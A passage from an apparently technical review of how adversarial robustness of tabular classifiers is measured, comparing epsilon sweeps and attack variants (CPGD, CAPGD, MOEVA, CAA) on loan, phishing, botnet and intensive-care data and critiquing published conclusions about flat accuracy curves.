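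Training may also create a gap. Risse and colleagues examined image models trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. For two data sets, the slope of the curve changed at roughly that budget. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary just far enough from the records that a change of size epsilon can't cross it. The curve would then be fairly flat up to 0.1 and steeper beyond that.

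### Constraints leave nothing more to change

With feature constraints, m(x) becomes the size of the smallest valid change that changes the model's prediction. Suppose the applicant in the lender's example can't alter their years in the job. Then only the income weight counts towards the dual norm, and the L-infinity margin rises from 0.10 to 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

Another applicant has an income of 0.5 and years in the job of 0.2, which gives a score of −1.9. If the attack could change both features, an L-infinity change of 1.9/7, or about 0.27, would be enough for approval. With years locked, the attack can at most raise income to its upper limit of 1, which adds 1.5 and leaves the score at −0.4. This requires an epsilon of 0.5, and any larger budget allows the same records.

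Once epsilon is large enough to allow every change the constraints permit, accuracy under attack levels off at the share of records that the model classifies correctly and that no valid change can push into another class. This share can be large when the model relies on features an attacker can't alter. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) gives a patient's blood type and a customer's past transactions as examples.

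Research on recourse studies the same problem from the applicant's side. Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing their own features. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, work out when it exists for a linear model that uses its features and predicts both classes:

- If a person can change every feature the model uses, everyone has recourse.
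- If no feature has limits, one changeable feature is enough, because a large enough change to it can outweigh all the others.
- If all features have limits and at least one is fixed, some people may have no recourse.

Most constrained tables fit the last case. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves versions of the last two results for models that make predictions from labelled examples in their input.

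A model's designers can also create such a plateau deliberately. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) studies a malware detector that checks which short byte sequences occur in a file. It assumes that an attacker can add sequences but can't remove any, since removing them could break the program. The budget is then the number of additions, an L0 limit. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences let every malicious file evade an ordinary logistic regression model.

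The researchers then trained a version with no negative weights, so an added sequence could raise its malware score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. This model detected 88.5% of unaltered malware, and additions can't lower that figure at any budget. The ordinary model detected 98.7% before the attack and none after 41 additions. Training without negative weights reduced clean accuracy from 95.5% to 91.1%.

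### The unbounded-attack check

Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input. They argue that with no limit on the size of the change, any attack should eventually reach 100% success, even if only by turning the input into a real example of another class. If it doesn't, researchers are applying the attack incorrectly.

This works for images because an attacker can set every pixel. In a table with constraints, even a perfect attack may never reach 100% success. It would fail on the lender's second applicant at any epsilon, and on every file that the non-negative malware detector catches. Carlini and colleagues warn against applying their checklist mechanically, since some strong defences don't meet every item.

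The check needs a different target when constraints apply. Researchers can first remove the constraints and confirm that the attack reaches 100% success, which tests the basic search. They can then restore the constraints and compare the share of records on which the attack fails with the share that no valid change can cause the model to misclassify. The difference is the share that the attack missed.

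For a linear model where the only constraints are locked features and value ranges, this share is easy to calculate by setting each free feature to the limit that most helps the attacker and checking whether the prediction changes. Ustun and colleagues use integer programming to handle whole numbers and categories as well. In their experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find the best change or prove that none existed.

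Other models require a search through every record that a person could reach. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, did this for three credit data sets, after dividing continuous features into discrete values. The table shows the share of rejected applicants for whom no permitted change of any size would lead to approval:

| Data set | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
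|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| german | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures include applicants the model wrongly rejected, so they aren't exactly robust accuracies. But they show that a real plateau can be well above zero and that its height can vary greatly between models on the same data.

The result also depends on which constraints the researchers enforce. For logistic regression on heloc, approval appeared possible for about 99% of rejected applicants when the search required only that integer features stay whole numbers and that certain features not decrease. With the full set of constraints, it was possible for 77.8%.

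We can sometimes prove that a successful change exists without finding it. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and a rejected applicant could match any of 30 of them through permitted changes. If the model wrongly rejects fewer than 30 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 30, so the applicant has a way to be approved. Kothari and colleagues prove the general result. An attack that fails on such an applicant has missed a successful change, however large its budget.

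They also tested DiCE, a tool that searches for changes that would reverse a prediction. On heloc, it found no change for 42.7% of the applicants whom XGBoost rejected. That figure includes 21.6% for whom no permitted change existed and 21.1% for whom DiCE missed one. For another 42.1%, its proposed change broke the constraints. If we treat DiCE as an attack and count invalid changes as failures, the model appears to withstand it on 84.8% of rejected applicants, though a perfect attack would have failed on only 22.3%.

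## Experiments that vary epsilon

Under a perfect attack, robust accuracy falls or stays level as epsilon grows. In published experiments, some accuracy curves fall steadily, some hardly move and some rise. The shape depends on the data, the model and the attack, and often on which budgets the researchers tested.

In the 2024 study *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues attacked five neural networks on four data sets with feature constraints. They used L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5, which gives 20 curves, one for each combination of network and data set.

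### How the 2024 sweeps worked

The loan and botnet data are two of the four data sets:

- URL has 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, described by 63 features.
- LCLD has 1.2 million loans. Borrowers failed to repay 20% of them.
- CTU, the botnet data, has 198,128 records of network traffic.
- WiDS has 91,713 intensive-care patients with 186 features. About 9% of the patients died.

The five networks differ in how they handle features. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention to weight some features more than others for each record. RLN learns a separate penalty for each of its weights and ends up with few connections. STG learns gates that switch whole features on or off. VIME first learns to fill in missing values, then applies what it has learned to classification.

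The attack, called CAA, has two stages:

1. A gradient attack, CAPGD, takes ten steps from the original record and, in a separate attempt, from a random point within the budget. Its step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls. After each step, CAPGD pulls the record back within epsilon and recalculates any feature that follows from the others, such as a loan's instalment.
2. If CAPGD fails on a record, a genetic algorithm called MOEVA takes over. It produces 100 altered records in each of 100 generations and keeps the most promising ones, judged by whether they fool the model, how small the change is and whether they meet the constraints.

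The accuracies below are averages over five runs and, as before, cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise.

A budget of 5 restricts attacks much less on the loan data than on the botnet data. At most 28 of the 47 loan columns can change. If each column runs from 0 to 1, no change can be larger than √28, or about 5.3, so a budget of 5 hardly limits the attack. In the botnet data, 432 columns can change and the corresponding maximum is about 20.8, so the same budget rules out most of the possible changes.

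Simonetto and colleagues report that a larger epsilon lowered accuracy in 16 of the 20 cases, by between 1.2 and 81.4 points. The exceptions are probably STG and TabNet on the botnet data, and RLN and TabNet on the loan data, whose accuracies changed by less than half a point or not at all.

### Steady falls

Nine of the 20 curves fall at every step. These are the curves for all five models on the phishing data and four of the five on the intensive-care data. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the accuracy on unaltered records in the "No attack" column.

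| Data | Model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 31.5 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4 | 36.5 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Phishing | VIME | 92.5 | 69.7 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Phishing | TabNet | 93.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 61.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
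| Intensive care | RLN | 77.5 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| Intensive care | VIME | 72.3 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |

On the phishing data, every model's accuracy eventually falls below 3% as the budget grows, but some models lose accuracy at smaller budgets than others. At a budget of 0.25, TabNet has lost 72 percentage points and STG only 12. STG loses another 23 points between 0.25 and 0.5, and 42 more between 0.5 and 1.

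The intensive-care curves fall more gradually, and some are close to straight lines up to an epsilon of 1. RLN loses 7.7 points over the first 0.25 of budget, 8.9 over the next 0.25 and 19.4 over the next 0.5, a rate of 31 to 39 points per unit of epsilon. The distances at which the attack starts to succeed on individual records are therefore spread fairly evenly over this range.

If RLN's accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero at an epsilon between 2 and 2.5. The study tested no budget between 1 and 5, so the curve could be flat for more than half of that range.

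Whether accuracy appears to depend on epsilon can depend on which budgets a researcher tests. RLN's accuracy on the phishing data falls from 36.5% to 10.8% as epsilon doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, but only from 2.7% to 2.3% as epsilon grows fivefold from 1 to 5. A researcher who tested only 1 and 5 might reasonably report that epsilon makes no difference.

### Flat near clean accuracy

The best-known flat result comes from the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues looked at this data set more closely because some of its models had withstood the attack at a budget of 0.5. They concluded that the maximum perturbation "has little impact on the effectiveness of the attack". These are the five curves behind that statement:

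| Model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 56.1 | 40.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The statement is exactly true of STG. In five runs at four budgets, the attack didn't cause this model to misclassify any record that it had classified correctly.

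The statement is nearly right for RLN. The botnet test set has about 55,000 records, and roughly 400 of them are botnet traffic, so each botnet record accounts for a quarter of a percentage point. The fall from 95.2% to 94.0% is about five records. The average and the spread between runs stay the same from epsilon 0.5 to 5, so the larger budget almost certainly didn't help the attack.

TabTransformer's accuracy hardly changes up to an epsilon of 1, then drops by 8.6 points, or about 35 records, by an epsilon of 5. A sweep that stopped at 1 would have grouped this model with STG.

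The statement that epsilon has "little impact" doesn't hold for VIME, which loses 39 points by the first budget and another 22 by an epsilon of 1. It is accurate for STG, RLN and TabNet over the whole range, although STG and RLN withstand the attack on nearly every record and TabNet fails on all of them.

#### Separate sweeps for each attack

An earlier preprint from the same project makes it possible to see which part of the attack produced these curves. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, tested RLN, TabTransformer and VIME on the phishing, loan and botnet data at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They ran four attacks separately:

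- CPGD is a version of PGD that adds a penalty for broken constraints to the loss.
- CAPGD was at that time an earlier version of the gradient attack described above.
- MOEVA is the genetic algorithm.
- CAA combines the other three.

On the botnet data, the gradient attacks CPGD and CAPGD had no effect at any budget. Accuracy stayed at its clean level of 97.8% for RLN, 95.3% for TabTransformer and 95.1% for VIME in every run. All of CAA's effect on this data set came from the genetic search.

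However, the preprint doesn't independently support the botnet finding. CAA's results for the three models at epsilon values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are the same in both papers to the last decimal, so they almost certainly come from the same experiment.

The preprint adds a second data set with flat curves. The researchers ran every attack twice, once with knowledge of the constraints and once without. Without it, the attacker knows each feature's type and range but not the relations between features, and the scoring still rejects any record that breaks those relations.

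On the loan data, accuracy depended on epsilon only when the attacker knew the constraints. With that knowledge, raising epsilon from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy under CAA from 27.3% to 8.0% for TabTransformer and from 22.4% to 2.2% for VIME. Without it, accuracy under CAA stayed at 67.1% for TabTransformer and 65.5% for VIME at all three budgets. The two gradient attacks were even less effective without this knowledge. Under them, each of the three models had the same accuracy at every budget, between 66.6% and 70.6%, which is presumably its clean accuracy.

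Four attacks, two levels of knowledge and nine combinations of model and data give 72 curves for models with ordinary training. We can call a curve flat if accuracy varies by less than 1.5 points between budgets of 0.25 and 1:

| Data | Flat curves when the attacker knows the constraints | Flat curves when the attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Loans | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
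| Botnet | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Half of the 72 curves (36) are flat by this measure. Of these, 32 lie within four points of clean accuracy, two are near zero, and two are at 54.2%, about 14 points below RLN's clean accuracy on the loan data. The 72 curves aren't independent evidence, since CAA includes the other attacks, but they show that flat curves are common in this range and also occur outside the botnet data.

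### Flat near zero

In the 2024 sweeps, three curves are flat because accuracy under attack is already close to zero at the smallest budget. TabNet's accuracy on the botnet data is 0.0% at every budget. On the loan data, as the budget rises from 0.25 to 5, RLN's accuracy goes from 0.0% to 0.1% and TabNet's from 0.7% to 0.3%.

Without an attack, these models classify 96.1%, 68.3% and 67.4% of the same records correctly. All or nearly all of the fall in accuracy therefore happens between 0 and 0.25, where the study has no measurements. The attack might need a budget of 0.2 to break TabNet on the botnet data, or 0.002 might be enough. TabNet would be far more fragile in the second case, but its accuracy would be zero at every attack budget tested in both cases.

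Testing smaller budgets would settle this. It would also show whether these curves have the same gradual shape as those on the phishing data, but over a narrower range of budgets, or whether accuracy collapses all at once.

### Falls that level off partway

In some cases, accuracy falls a long way as epsilon increases, then levels off well above zero. VIME's accuracy on the botnet data, for example, is 34.0% at an epsilon of 1, where the attack breaks nearly two thirds of the records that the model classified correctly. At an epsilon of 5, the accuracy and the spread between runs are the same.

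The attack, rather than the model, may cause a plateau like this. In the 2023 preprint, RLN's accuracy under CAA on the phishing data also levelled off, at 12.3% for a budget of 0.5 and 11.5% for 1. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues repeated the sweep with a revised gradient stage and measured 10.8% and 2.7% at the same budgets.

Both studies almost certainly used the same model, because the genetic search gave identical results in each at a budget of 0.5. The revision improved CAA by only 1.5 points at that budget but by nearly nine points at a budget of 1, and the plateau disappeared.

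The accuracy at which a curve levels off can also vary between attacks in the same paper. Against RLN on the loan data, the preprint's CAPGD left accuracies of 29.9%, 26.5% and 24.5% at the three budgets, while CPGD left 4.9%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Both curves are fairly flat, but the model appears much more robust under CAPGD than under CPGD.

#### Tabular foundation models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to tabular foundation models, a newer type of model trained on large numbers of synthetic tables before it is given any real one. A researcher supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

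The researchers tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with up to 10,000 rows of context. They ran CAA on the phishing, loan and intensive-care data at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They couldn't include the botnet data, because these models accept at most 500 features.

They conclude that epsilon has "low to no impact" on robust accuracy, except on the intensive-care data. On the other two data sets, accuracy fell somewhat as epsilon rose from 0.25 to 0.5, then levelled off. On the intensive-care data, it kept falling after 0.5, though more slowly.

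The plateau's height matters here. The researchers show the sweeps only as graphs, but they give exact accuracies for unaltered records and for a budget of 0.5:

| Data | TabPFNv2, no attack | TabPFNv2, ε = 0.5 | TabICL, no attack | TabICL, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 59.7 | 9.0 | 59.6 | 10.2 |
| Phishing | 97.1 | 25.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 |
| Intensive care | 70.7 | 30.8 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

Accuracy falls by 40 to 77 points between no attack and a budget of 0.5. "Low to no impact" therefore applies only to the budgets in the sweep, and mainly to those above 0.5. On the loan and phishing data, larger budgets reduce accuracy only a little further.

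The phishing plateau isn't a firm limit either, since a longer genetic search at the same epsilon lowered accuracy further.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. An earlier version called the robustness of the foundation models "very sensitive to the epsilon budgets". In the current version, an appendix on ordinary neural networks says that epsilon "drastically affects" their robustness and that foundation models follow similar trends on the same data.

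This is hard to reconcile with the phishing results. When the budget rose from 0.5 to 1 in the 2024 sweeps, STG fell from 58.0% to 16.1% and VIME from 49.5% to 15.9%. But Djilani and colleagues describe the foundation models' curves as flat over the same range.

Part of the disagreement may come from the epsilon we start measuring from. Every model in these experiments is sensitive to epsilon on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data if we start from zero, but only some are if we start from 0.5.

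#### Curves without feature constraints

*TabAttackBench* comes from a different research group and uses a different design. It attacks four models on 11 data sets and doesn't require the altered records to obey relations between features. Its budgets start at zero and include values as small as 0.01, so its curves cover the small budgets that the other sweeps leave out.

BIM and PGD each took ten steps of size ε/10, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget if every step goes in the same direction. A flat curve of accuracy against ε therefore can't be explained by steps that were too short to reach the edge.

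The curves show attack success rates, so they rise where the curves above fall. They start at each model's ordinary error rate, which is 36.3% for logistic regression on the Higgs physics data and 2.6% for the MLP on the breast cancer data.

Every attack reached a high success rate on Electricity, a data set about electricity prices. Even Carlini-Wagner, one of the weaker attacks elsewhere in the benchmark, came close to 100% against three of the four models. On Adult and on COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending, the L-infinity attacks did better than DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

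He and colleagues also report that attacks needed larger budgets to reach the same success rates against the two transformer models than against logistic regression and the MLP, particularly on Adult. This can't be true for every attack at every success rate. FGSM's success rate against the MLP on Adult levelled off only at a budget of 1, the largest they tested, so its success rate against either transformer can't have levelled off at a larger budget.

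Nearly all the curves for the L-infinity attacks level off, usually early. According to the paper's list of plateau values, FGSM's curve had levelled off by a budget of 0.3 in 37 of the 44 combinations of model and data. DeepFool's budgets limit the L2 distance, and its curve had levelled off by 0.3 in only 11 combinations.

The success rate at which attacks level off varies here too. Several attacks on Electricity levelled off near 100%, while Carlini-Wagner's success rate against logistic regression on the jm1 software data never rose above the model's error rate on unperturbed data.

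### Accuracy that rises with epsilon

Four curves in the 2024 sweeps turn upwards by more than one point between budgets of 1 and 5:

| Data | Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Loans | VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

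STG's rise of 10.4 points is much larger than the variation between runs, which was less than one point at either budget. The model and the records were the same at both budgets, so the attack must have missed successful changes at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one.

Carrying the lowest accuracy forward removes the rise and gives 38.5% for STG at an epsilon of 5. However, the plateau between 1 and 5 is a product of this correction, and the model's true accuracy at 5 could be far below 38.5%. If a paper reports only corrected curves, readers can't tell this plateau from one where the attack kept working properly but couldn't make the model misclassify any more records.

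One might suspect that this problem affects only very large budgets, since 5 is close to the maximum possible change in the loan data. The phishing results in the 2023 preprint show otherwise. These are the accuracies against CPGD:

| Model | Attacker knows the constraints | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | yes | 56.5 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| RLN | no | 74.2 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| TabTransformer | yes | 47.7 | 21.8 | 8.7 |
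| TabTransformer | no | 49.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| VIME | yes | 76.7 | 54.7 | 24.4 |
| VIME | no | 77.6 | 57.0 | 44.2 |

When the attacker didn't know the constraints, doubling epsilon from 0.25 to 0.5 raised TabTransformer's accuracy from 49.2% to 81.8%. Every perturbation allowed at 0.25 is also allowed at 0.5, so a perfect attack at 0.5 would have left accuracy at 49.2% or lower. The measured 81.8% therefore overstates the model's robustness by at least 32.6 points. Under CAPGD, accuracy rose similarly, from 50.7% to 80.8%.

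VIME's accuracy fell with every increase in epsilon on the same data and against the same attack, again when the attacker didn't know the constraints. When the attacker knew them, the rise disappeared for TabTransformer but only partly for RLN, whose accuracy went back up by seven points as epsilon increased from 0.5 to 1.

The genetic search, by contrast, became more effective as the budget grew. When it ran without knowledge of the constraints, RLN's accuracy on the phishing data fell from 37.9% to 24.3% and then 23.3%. RLN's accuracy under CAA also fell, from 37.1% to 22.4% and then 22.0%, because CAA counts a record as broken if any of its stages succeeds. Accuracy under a combined attack can therefore keep falling as the budget grows even though one of the attack's stages becomes less effective.

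BIM's falling success rates against FT-Transformer in *TabAttackBench* show that the problem isn't peculiar to attacks that handle constraints.

### How general the flat result is

Averages over the five models give a rough comparison of the four data sets in the 2024 sweeps:

| Data | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 93.4 | 48.2 | 27.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
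| Intensive care | 76.5 | 58.6 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 5.2 |
| Loans | 67.7 | 20.2 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Botnet | 95.9 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 62.0 |

As epsilon rises from 0.25 to 5, average accuracy falls by 47 points on the phishing data, 53 on the intensive-care data, 8 on the loan data and 6 on the botnet data. Accuracy can therefore depend strongly on epsilon even when a data set has feature constraints.

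The botnet average is also misleading. Three models have accuracies above 86% at every budget, and TabNet's is zero. Only VIME, at a budget of 0.25, has an accuracy near 60% or 70%.

The loan and botnet curves look flatter partly because the smallest budget tested is 0.25, and about four fifths of the total fall in average accuracy on both data sets has already happened by then. On the intensive-care data, only a quarter has. Testing the same budgets on every data set therefore measures different stages of the decline.

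The largest budget tested also matters. On the botnet data, TabTransformer seemed unaffected until the budget reached 5, which is only about a quarter of the largest possible change to the columns an attacker controls. Larger budgets might lower its accuracy further, and could in principle affect STG and RLN too. On the loan data, a budget of 5 is already close to the largest possible change.

Of the 20 curves, only those for STG and RLN on the botnet data stay near clean accuracy across the whole range of epsilon. This is a much narrower finding than "epsilon has little impact". The result depends on both the architecture and the dataset, because STG and RLN lose accuracy steadily on the phishing and intensive-care data as epsilon grows, and VIME and TabNet are fragile on the botnet data.

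The evidence also comes from few sources. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers share researchers, data sets and attack code, and in several cases the same trained models. *TabAttackBench* is independent and finds plateaus on most of its data sets, but it doesn't impose relations between features, so it can't confirm the botnet result.

Tree-based models are the largest gap in these experiments. Banks and insurers use them widely, but Djilani and colleagues left XGBoost and random forests out of their epsilon sweeps because gradient attacks don't work on them. In the Iris experiment by Khazanchi and colleagues, the attack success rate against XGBoost levelled off and then doubled at a larger budget, so a plateau in a tree-based model may not hold as epsilon increases.

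## Experiments that hold epsilon fixed and change the attack

Raising epsilon gives an attack more altered records to choose from. It often changes the attack too, because many attacks calculate their step size from epsilon. If accuracy then stays the same, it may be that none of the extra records fool the model, or the attack may have failed to find the ones that do.

Holding epsilon fixed helps to separate these cases. The model, records, constraints and budget stay the same, so the true robust accuracy is a single number and every attack gives an upper limit on it. The model is not robust on a record if it misclassifies even one valid altered version within the budget. If a second attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, the model was never robust on those 80% of records, and the first attack was too weak to show it.

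The test is conclusive only if the second attack does better than the first. Otherwise, the model may be robust, or both attacks may have the same weakness.

### A longer search on the botnet data

In the 2024 epsilon sweeps, RLN's accuracy on the botnet data stayed at 94.0% as the budget rose from 0.5 to 5, and STG's stayed at 95.3% throughout. Simonetto and colleagues also attacked these models at a fixed L2 budget of 0.5 but ran the genetic search, MOEVA, for longer.

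MOEVA keeps about 200 altered versions of a record and, in each generation, combines and randomly changes some of them to make 100 new ones. It needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. With the usual 100 generations, it tries about 10,000 altered versions of each record.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent under the full attack, CAA, as the number of generations grows:

| Model | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
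|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

For nearly every botnet record, RLN and VIME each misclassify some valid altered version within a budget of 0.5. That version is also within budgets of 1 and 5, so their true accuracy at those budgets is close to zero too. The sweep's figure of 94.0% for RLN at a budget of 5 was about 94 points too high.

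RLN's true accuracy under attack falls from 97.8% on clean data to zero by an epsilon of 0.5. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the true curve is flat from 0.5 to 5. The sweep correctly showed a flat curve over that range but overestimated the accuracy.

RLN's results also show that a small drop in accuracy after a small increase in effort doesn't mean the search has finished. Going from 50 to 100 generations lowered RLN's accuracy by only 1.8 points, but going from 100 to 200 lowered it by another 70.

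Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of steps in the gradient stage, CAPGD, from 5 to 100, and all five botnet accuracies stayed the same. RLN's accuracy was therefore flat both as epsilon grew and as the gradient steps increased, yet the model had almost no robustness at this budget.

Lengthening the search from 100 to 1,000 generations also reduced accuracy on the phishing data, from 58.0% to 43.7% for STG and from 11.0% to 0.3% for TabNet. The paper says that more generations reduced accuracy in only four of the 20 combinations of model and data, but its figures show falls of more than one point in 12.

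On the loan data, TabTransformer's accuracy rose from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that MOEVA was discarding successful records. Its search also aims to keep the change small and meet the constraints, so it can drop a valid record that fools the model in favour of one that does better on another goal. When they tested this with a population ten times as large, the success rate rose steadily with the number of generations, but the search took 3.4 times as long.

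### Why a larger epsilon may not have helped the search

TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation for the researchers' code, suggests why the botnet curves were so flat. The function that sets up MOEVA takes the number of generations and the population size but no epsilon argument, although the list of parameters below it includes one. In the paper's outline of CAA, a check after each stage counts an altered record as a success if it is valid, fools the model and lies within epsilon.

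If MOEVA doesn't use epsilon while it searches, a larger budget only loosens that final check. The gradient stage never succeeds on the botnet data, so MOEVA would start from the same records at every budget and, with the same random seeds, run the same search. Raising epsilon from 0.5 to 5 would then help the attack only if the search had found successful records at distances between those values.

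This would explain why RLN's average accuracy and the spread between runs were the same at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 5. It also fits TabTransformer's fall from 95.1% to 86.5% between budgets of 1 and 5, if the search had found some records that fooled the model but were more than 1 away. This explanation is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't test it and the code may pass epsilon to the search in some other way.

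### What remains open for STG

STG's accuracy on the botnet data didn't change when epsilon rose from 0.25 to 5 or when the number of generations rose from 50 to 1,000, both 20-fold increases. However, no reported experiment raised both at once, and RLN's results show that a search can make little progress for a long time before it succeeds.

Simonetto and colleagues suggest that the constraints protect the botnet models by making the attack too hard. They tested this by enforcing only some of the 360 relations between features, keeping the budget at 0.5. Two are equalities, one for packets sent and one for packets received. Each involves 90 features and requires two sums to match. Another 34 limit the average packet size to 1,500 bytes, and the remaining 324 require one value not to exceed another, such as a minimum and its maximum.

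These are the accuracies under CAPGD alone:

| Relations enforced | RLN | VIME | TabNet | TabTransformer | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the equality for packets sent | 97.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the 34 packet-size limits | 75.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| Only the 324 orderings | 97.2 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| A random 10% of the orderings | 85.2 | 11.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 95.3 |

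One equality was enough to make CAPGD fail on every record. The attack can repair an equality when one side is a single feature, by setting that feature to the required value. Both sides of this equality are sums, so the repair doesn't apply, which probably explains the failure.

Removing constraints also allows more altered records, so lower accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the attack was weak under the full set of constraints. But for RLN, VIME and TabNet, the genetic search found valid records with all 360 relations in force, and CAPGD missed them, probably because of the constraints.

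The constraints don't explain why two models stayed accurate under the full attack. STG's accuracy was 95.3% in every version of this test, including those that used the genetic search, and TabTransformer's never fell below 94.3%. The researchers proposed the constraints to explain these two models' results, but that explanation fits the other three models much better.

STG's result may come from its gates, which switch off whole features. If the open gates pass only features that an attacker can't change, no valid change to the input can alter a prediction, and STG's true robust accuracy is 95.3% at every epsilon. Anyone with the trained model could check which gates are open, but the paper doesn't report this.

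Another possibility is that STG's output is nearly constant over most of the permitted region but changes abruptly somewhere the attacks haven't searched. The gradient would then be close to zero in most of the region, and MOEVA would have little information about which altered records were closer to success. No published study tests either possibility.

### Two gradient attacks with the same budget

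On the loan data, the choice of gradient attack made almost the whole difference between apparent robustness and complete failure. The table gives accuracies for the same models at an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
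| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under CPGD, all five models look perfectly robust. CAPGD shows that RLN fails on nearly every record it had classified correctly.

CPGD's penalty for broken constraints adds up how far a record is from meeting each one. For example, a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, and the borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. An altered record with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 12 for the term and 2 for the accounts, or 14 altogether.

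Simonetto and colleagues kept this penalty in CAPGD and changed how the attack moves:

- **Adaptive steps.** At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves its step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there.
- **Momentum.** Each move is a weighted mix of the new gradient step (75%) and the previous move (25%).
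- **Two starts.** CAPGD adds a random start in case the original record leads only to invalid ones.
- **Repair.** CAPGD uses an improved procedure to recalculate features that follow from others.

They then removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. These are the results on the loan data:

| Model | Full CAPGD | No repair | No original start | No random start | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
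| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

Every part of the attack helps on this data set. On the phishing and intensive-care data, repair makes almost no difference and the adaptive steps matter most. Removing the adaptive steps raises TabNet's accuracy on the intensive-care data from 10.2% to 42.3%.

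But none of these parts alone accounts for the gap between CPGD and CAPGD. Removing any one of them left RLN's accuracy on the loan data at or below 5.3%, compared with 68.3% under CPGD. The researchers didn't test CAPGD without momentum.

### How far CPGD could move

CPGD's published step schedule suggests another cause. For step k of a run of K steps, counting from zero, the step size is

ηₖ = ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋),

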